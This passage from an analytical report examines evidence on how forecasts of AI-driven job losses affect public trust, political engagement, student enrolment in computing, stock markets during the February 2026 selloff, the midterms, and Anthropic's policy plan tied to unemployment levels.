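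This is surprising given the small effects of other short texts, but the study's design partly explains it. Granulo and colleagues compared two opposite scenarios, so the difference includes any trust that people gained by reading that AI would create jobs. The choice of comparison also mattered in Battiston's experiment, where the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points compared with no speech, but by 9.3 points compared with the optimistic one.

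The participants were also responding to a scenario rather than a forecast they could doubt. Someone who imagines a country where machines have eliminated more jobs than they created may well expect people there to lose faith in the government, without trusting parliament any less today. The experiments show that people connect job losses with political failure, but they are weaker evidence that news reports about AI are already damaging trust.

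We also don't know why the scenarios had this effect. The University of Vienna, where two of the researchers work, says the study did not look at the psychological mechanisms. People may blame politicians for allowing job losses, or a gloomy scenario may make them gloomier about everything, including politics. Comparing the scenarios with an equally gloomy text about something else, such as a flood, would help to separate these explanations.

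All three samples come from the same team. Until other researchers repeat the experiment with a neutral text for comparison, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

### Signing petitions and using AI

People who worry about AI do not necessarily do anything about it. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, 45 percent of those who read no speech were willing to sign one of three petitions about AI. The optimistic and balanced speeches reduced that share by about 3 points, but the pessimistic speech had no significant effect. The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is therefore true only of the optimistic and balanced speeches.

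Almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they were willing to sign a petition and chose one, but only around 3 percent signed, or about one in 14 of those who had said they would. If that ratio held in every group, a fall of 3 percentage points in willingness would mean a fall of only 0.2 points in signatures. The researchers could not check this because they could not match signatures to speeches. The link to the petition came at the end of the survey, when many people were probably tired of answering questions.

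The two experiments on political engagement had opposite results. In Granulo and colleagues' experiment, people who read about job losses were less willing to engage politically than people who read about job creation. In Battiston's, people who read the pessimistic speech were about 4 points more willing to sign a petition than those who read the optimistic one.

One possible explanation is that only some of the texts offered a way to respond. The pessimistic speech came with a politician's promise to protect workers, and the petitions made specific demands, but the scenario in the other experiment described the result as if it had already happened. People may give up when they read that AI will take jobs whatever anyone does, but act when they read that the government could prevent it. Neither team tested this. Researchers could give everyone the same forecast and add a sentence for half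 of them about what voters could change.

Aoki and colleagues asked workers whether they wanted to use generative AI in their jobs. In Japan, 75 percent of those who read the 47 percent estimate wanted to, compared with 70 percent of those who read the 14 percent estimate. In the United States, the share was 63 percent in both groups. Willingness to learn about AI did not clearly change in either country.

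Indeed Hiring Lab presents the Japanese result in a way that makes it look much larger. It reports that each extra point of expected job replacement within a year raised the intention to use AI by 4.9 percentage points, while an extra point within five or ten years raised it by 2.2 or 1.4. These are three descriptions of the same 5-point difference. Reading 47 percent instead of 14 raised Japanese forecasts by about 1 point for one year, 2.3 for five years and 3.6 for ten:

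1.0 × 4.9 ≈ 2.3 × 2.2 ≈ 3.6 × 1.4 ≈ 5

The one-year figure is the largest only because people changed their one-year forecasts the least, and it would be a mistake to apply it to bigger changes in belief. If Japanese workers raised their one-year forecasts by 10 points, the figure would imply a 49-point rise in the intention to use AI, which is impossible because 70 percent already intend to use it.

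The 5-point increase appeared in one experiment, in one of two countries. Aoki and colleagues tested many outcomes, including expectations about inflation, investment and wages, so a few differences would probably have appeared by chance. The increase could still be real, since a worker who expects AI to replace many jobs would have reason to learn to work with it.

### One text and years of headlines

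Participants in these experiments usually read one short text, while someone who follows the news has seen hundreds of reports about AI and jobs. To estimate the effect of news coverage from the experiments, we would need to know how long the effect of one text lasts and whether the effects of many texts add up.

The evidence on how long effects last is mixed. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no difference in policy views between the groups. Arntz and colleagues surveyed 2,225 of their American participants again after four weeks, and the reassuring text still affected what they believed. This may be partly because the reassuring text gave people a fact to remember, while the speeches mostly brought a subject to mind. The longer gap in the first study, during which Trump won the American election and the German government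 collapsed, may also have mattered.

The effects of reading several pessimistic texts cannot simply be added up. Suppose the effect of the pessimistic speech halves every four weeks, and someone reads a similar text every week. If each text had the full effect, the total would level off at about 6.3 times the effect of a single speech, or 42 percentage points. Since 64 percent of people already wanted politicians to intervene, the share would reach 106 percent. Later texts must therefore have less effect than earlier ones, but the experiments do not show how much less.

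Participants, including those who read no speech, had also been reading about AI for years before they took part, so the researchers were measuring the effect of one more text. A small effect could mean that forecasts of job losses do not persuade people, or that earlier forecasts had already persuaded them.

Battiston's results offer some support for the second possibility. The pessimistic and balanced speeches raised the share of people who mentioned job losses mostly among those who had started out optimistic, and the optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. If most optimists have already changed their minds, another pessimistic article will persuade few people.

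In some ways the experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a single news report. Participants had to answer questions about the speech before they could go on, which newspaper readers rarely have to do. The main effects were about twice as large among those who made few mistakes on these questions, so a headline that someone scrolls past may have almost no effect. Outside the experiments, people also choose what they read and hear from both sides. But the balanced speech still raised demand for intervention by 4 points, so hearing both sides does not necessarily cancel the effect.

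In other ways, the experiments may understate the effect. An imaginary politician or an unnamed "well-known study" has little authority. A forecast from the head of an AI company is harder to dismiss, particularly if the reader's employer announces layoffs the same week.

Workers' fears have changed more than these experiments would suggest. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reports a sharp rise in fears of losing a job to AI. The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings over the following year has nearly doubled from 11 percent at the end of 2024. Those who worried about AI expected to save less, although economists usually expect people who fear for their jobs to save more. These workers may have expected to earn less or already been short of money, so the survey does not show that fear of AI changed their plans.

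No single text in the experiments by Battiston and Arntz clearly changed how safe people felt in their own jobs. Workers' fears could have risen because of many reports adding up, but also because of better AI systems, a weak market for new recruits or a colleague's dismissal. People in all of these experiments read in a single sitting. To separate the effect of the news from the other causes, researchers would have to spend months changing what randomly chosen people read and tracking their fears, savings and job searches.

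## How expectations change what students, investors and legislators do

A forecast about jobs can change how many jobs there are, because students, employers and legislators act on it. A forecast that causes what it predicts is a "self-fulfilling prophecy", a term the sociologist Robert Merton coined in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because a false rumour of insolvency leads its customers to withdraw their money. People's responses can also prevent what a forecast predicts.

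### How a forecast changes its own outcome

Suppose a city's firms need 100 bookkeepers, and 100 people will do the work for $50,000 a year. (The numbers here and in the next example are illustrative.) Many news outlets then report a forecast that AI will replace bookkeepers. Some people train for other work, so only 80 are available at $50,000. If each extra $1,000 of pay attracts one more person, firms would have to pay $70,000 to get all 100.

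The result depends on the cost of AI. If a system can do one bookkeeper's work for $60,000, firms raise pay to $60,000, hire 90 people and use AI for the other ten jobs. Those ten jobs are lost because of the forecast, since no firm would have bought the system at the old wage. If the system costs $90,000, firms raise pay to $70,000 and hire all 100 people. The forecast turns out wrong, and the bookkeepers who ignored it earn 40 percent more than before.

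A forecast can also prompt laws that make it wrong. Suppose AI would eliminate 100,000 jobs a year for five years if the government did nothing. An economist forecasts a loss of 500,000 jobs, and alarmed legislators offer tax credits that persuade employers to keep 40,000 of those jobs each year. The loss is then 300,000. The forecast looks 200,000 jobs too high, but it was right about what would have happened without the credits.

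To judge a warning, we need to know whether it came true, whether people changed their behaviour because of it, and whether that changed the number of jobs. Almost all the evidence so far is about behaviour. For example, many executives say they have cut staff in anticipation of AI.

### Students and computing degrees

US undergraduate enrolment in computing fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent. The table uses figures from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

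| Change from fall 2025 | Computing | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates at four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Undergraduates at two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate students | −10.4% | +2.0% |

These figures are preliminary. They cover nearly eight million students at the about 46 percent of institutions that had sent in data, and final numbers will follow in January (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*).

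Computing enrolment at four-year colleges had already fallen 8.1 percent the year before, from about 659,700 undergraduates to 606,100 in fall 2025, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. Over the two years, these colleges have lost about a fifth of their computing students. Before that, the number of computer science bachelor's degrees awarded each year had risen from about 56,000 in 2014 to 122,000 in 2024.

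Total enrolment is a slow and rather misleading measure of what new students choose. If a four-year course has 100 students in each year and the next intake is 87, the total falls only from 400 to 387, or 3 percent. The intake would have to halve for recruitment alone to cut the total by 12.4 percent. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers university departments, found that the intake of new bachelor's students fell by 12.9 percent in 2025, while the number of degrees awarded rose by 12.8 percent to a record. Enrolment therefore fell partly because unusually large classes graduated, and those students chose computing before ChatGPT existed.

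Other students switched subject or left. A woman who began a computer science degree in 2023 at Neumont, a small college in Utah, recalled that roughly half of her class was gone within three academic quarters, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026).

#### Fear of AI or a weak job market

Students had good reason to avoid computing even if they had never heard a forecast about AI. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that unemployment among recent computing graduates was around 7.1 percent, partly because so many people enrolled during the boom. Advertisements for software jobs on the website Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. A student whose older friends cannot find work may choose another subject for that reason alone.

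The two explanations also overlap, because AI may be one reason the job market is weak. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that in the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. If employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, that expectation affected students indirectly, by making jobs harder to find.

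Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, analysed more than 50 million course sections at 1,019 colleges. In 2025–26, enrolment in computer science classes at the average college fell by about 4.6 percent. He lists five possible causes, including weaker preparation in mathematics and competition from data science, but The Next Web reports that his data cannot separate them.

A drop in the number of foreign students also contributed. Matthew Holsapple, a researcher at the Clearinghouse, attributed the fall 2025 decline to both this and AI (Michigan Public, 2026). New limits on student loans may also have reduced graduate enrolment in 2026. But neither the loan limits nor the drop in foreign students is likely to explain much of the decline at two-year colleges, which teach no graduate students and relatively few foreign ones.

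Economists at Goldman Sachs ranked more than 180 majors by the risk that AI would displace workers in the jobs held by recent graduates of each major. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that students moved away from the riskier majors in 2025–26, by more than chance would explain, and that no such pattern existed before 2024–25. Enrolment fell by more than 10 percent in both computer science and computer programming, and rose by about 3 percent on average in healthcare and engineering.

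Eckhardt and Goldschlag reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI*. Using the exposure ratings from "GPTs are GPTs", they found that enrolment in the most exposed degrees was 8 percent higher than in 2017, despite the losses in computer science. Enrolment tended to grow more slowly in more exposed degrees between 2024 and 2025, but this could have been due to chance.

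Much of the disagreement is about engineering, which Goldman's economists treat as fairly safe and Eckhardt and Goldschlag count as highly exposed. A student who moves from computer science to engineering reduces their exposure to AI by the first measure but not by the second. Students probably don't consult either ranking. They have seen AI write programs, so they may be avoiding programming in particular. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* describes them as moving within science and technology rather than leaving it.

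The only direct evidence on whether AI affects what students choose to study is their own explanations. In a Gallup poll for the Lumina Foundation, 42 percent of bachelor's students said they had reconsidered their degree because of AI, and 16 percent had changed their field of study. Eckhardt and Goldschlag point out that the poll did not record the direction of these changes, so some students may have moved towards AI. In a much smaller survey, *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 79 percent of 80 high-school students said generative AI had not influenced their decision about studying computing. The rest split almost evenly between those it attracted and those it put off.

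Computing enrolment has fallen as AI has spread, and the polls make it likely that AI caused some of the fall. They do not show how much, or whether students were reacting to forecasts or to a shortage of jobs they could already see. Surveys found that AI put some medical students off radiology, but American hospitals continued to fill their radiology training places.

Neumont's chief executive, Aaron Reed, expects the forecast to be self-defeating. He told MarketWatch that falling enrolment and new demand for technical staff could eventually create a shortage of graduates. Reed sells computing degrees, so he has an interest in saying this, but his reasoning is sound if AI remains an expensive substitute for a junior programmer. The shortage would take years to arrive. Most students who enrolled in fall 2026 will graduate in 2030, and until then the large classes from the boom will still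 be looking for work.

### Investors and the falls of February 2026

Share prices react within hours, so the effect of a forecast on investors should be easier to trace. In early 2026 software shares fell twice on fears about AI, but only the second fall followed a forecast of mass unemployment.

On January 12, Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, and on January 30 it released 11 plug-ins for the agent, each for a particular office function. On February 3 an index of American software and services companies fell by nearly 4 percent. By the next day it had fallen for six sessions in a row and lost about $830 billion in value, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026).

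Investors were mainly worried about software companies losing customers. Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026) reports that new AI tools could automate legal, sales and marketing tasks, and that companies with large analytics businesses, such as Thomson Reuters, were among those hit hardest. The timing and which companies fell most are fairly good evidence that the tools caused much of the fall in share prices. They do not show that investors expected office workers to lose their jobs, since lawyers can switch research programs and keep their jobs.

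#### The Citrini scenario

On February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has fallen by 38 percent. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them dismiss more people. The dismissed workers spend less, and formerly reliable borrowers stop paying their mortgages.

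Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* opens with the statement that it is "a scenario, not a prediction". Its argument closely resembles the Triple Revolution committee's 1964 warning that people without wages could not buy what machines produced.

On Monday the Dow Jones index of large companies fell by more than 800 points. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called the essay the primary reason, and The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) said it had caused share prices to tumble. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the dip might have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

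There was also news about President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs. According to TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*, the financial media spent most of that day blaming the tariff news for the fall. The essay came out while the market was closed, so traders reacted to it and to the rest of the weekend's news at the same time. The timing therefore cannot be used to separate the effects of the essay and the tariff news.

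The pattern of losses suggests that the essay contributed to them. Shares in software, payments and delivery companies fell sharply, as did those of KKR, an investment firm that does private lending, where the scenario predicted large defaults. Shares in retailers and Apple held up, although these companies import much of what they sell and a tariff scare would normally hurt them. But some tariff news is good for importers, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

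The essay cannot explain most of software investors' losses that winter. *Claude Cowork Plugins Trigger a SaaS Stock Selloff* reports that an index of software companies fell by 25 percent between January 12 and February 23, and only the last of those trading days came after the essay. The claim that a forecast of unemployment moved the market therefore applies only to that day's losses, and it rests mostly on journalists' interpretation.

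Even on that day, sellers may not have believed the scenario. A trader who thinks an essay is nonsense can still profit by selling before people who take it seriously. The fall shows that investors were nervous about AI, but not how likely they thought 10.2 percent unemployment was.

Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight. He noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent on a year earlier. He argued that the spiral works only if wages collapse and the owners of AI spend none of their profits, because any profits they spend, invest or pay in tax become someone else's income. He also argued that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power, raising the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks.

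The point about spending is a good reply to a story in which demand disappears altogether. It is less reassuring about workers, since the owners of AI could spend their profits on data centres, which employ few people once built. Figures from 2026 also cannot refute a story about 2028, and the rise in job advertisements started from a low base after the 2022 peak.

Investors could make a forecast of job losses come true by rewarding companies that act on it. Block's share price jumped after it announced job cuts, and other chief executives will have noticed. But there is no good evidence that the fall in share prices in February 2026 led any company to dismiss staff.

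### Voters and the November midterms

Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses from AI before the November 2026 US midterm elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. They also campaigned on children's use of chatbots and on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

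The campaigns show that candidates thought job losses would matter to voters, but not that forecasts about AI changed how anyone voted. In experiments, reading pessimistic texts made people more likely to want politicians to act on AI but had much less effect on which policies they supported. A candidate may therefore gain more from a general promise to act on AI and jobs than from proposing a particular tax.

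### Laws that make employers report

So far, state legislators have mostly asked employers for information, as with the disclosure rules in Connecticut and California and the reporting bill in New York.

These measures followed both forecasts of job losses and layoff announcements, so their timing does not show which prompted legislators to act. The measures do not directly slow AI adoption. Employers can also leave AI out of their answers, as some may have done on New York's layoff form.

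Anthropic supports reporting requirements for employers and for AI companies, including itself. It recommends measuring things outsiders can observe, such as how much workers use AI and how productive they are at different levels of use. This would avoid New York's problem of relying on employers to say why they laid people off.

### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for US policy in which the government's response depends on the unemployment rate. The rate was 4.3 percent at the time (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*).

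| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans; insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work; tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits; payments to people whose benefits have run out; regulations and incentives that slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possible taxes on AI use or capital gains; possible basic income |

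The investment accounts come first because they need years to grow, so they would do little for anyone who lost a job soon. In the middle row, at around 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would support government rules on how fast firms replace people with AI, even though it sells AI. It wants the rules to apply to every firm because one that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

If the early measures worked, unemployment might never reach 10 percent, and Amodei's warnings would look exaggerated. He says he wants that outcome, and that he has warned about job losses to give governments and companies the best chance to respond. No part of the plan is yet known to have prevented a layoff, so it only illustrates how a forecast might lead people to prevent what it predicts.

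The unemployment rate is a familiar but awkward trigger because it can stay the same while young people find it harder to get a first job, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did when it reached 10 percent in 2009. Anthropic acknowledges the first problem and wants governments to also watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income, but it sets no thresholds for them. It also gives no number for the top level, where the historical peak could mean about 15 percent, as in April 2020, or about 25 percent, as in 1933.

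Other AI companies and politicians were discussing similar ideas that month. Huamani reports that Sam Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public a stake in AI companies. President Trump said he would talk to executives about "giving back" to the public, and predicted that this would make AI very popular. His prediction suggests that public hostility to AI can influence policy even while unemployment is low.

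#### Whether the plan serves the company

In the blog post *Anthropic's AI Jobs Paper*, software developer Schmalbach objects that the plan protects Anthropic's business. A reputation for responsibility helps the company sell AI to banks and governments, calms investors and gives it influence over future regulation. Taxpayers would pay for most of the early support, and AI companies would share their gains only later, if at all. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

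Amodei answered the general suspicion in an essay released with the plan. He thinks people worry about AI for good reasons, so he rejects the view, which he says is popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing". His company adds that voluntary action by businesses cannot replace government rules that hold all of them to the same standard. It says it is willing to help fund the policies it recommends, and it has committed $200 million to policy research and $150 million to an early-career fellowship programme.

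This reply addresses motive better than it addresses Schmalbach's complaint about who pays and when. Public funds would pay for the wage insurance and tax credits at the first level. Anthropic mentions taxes on AI use only at the highest level, as one possibility among several, and writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that situation. The one exception is its suggestion to fund the investment accounts partly with shares in AI companies. This could start while unemployment is still low, but Anthropic does not say how many of its own shares it would give.
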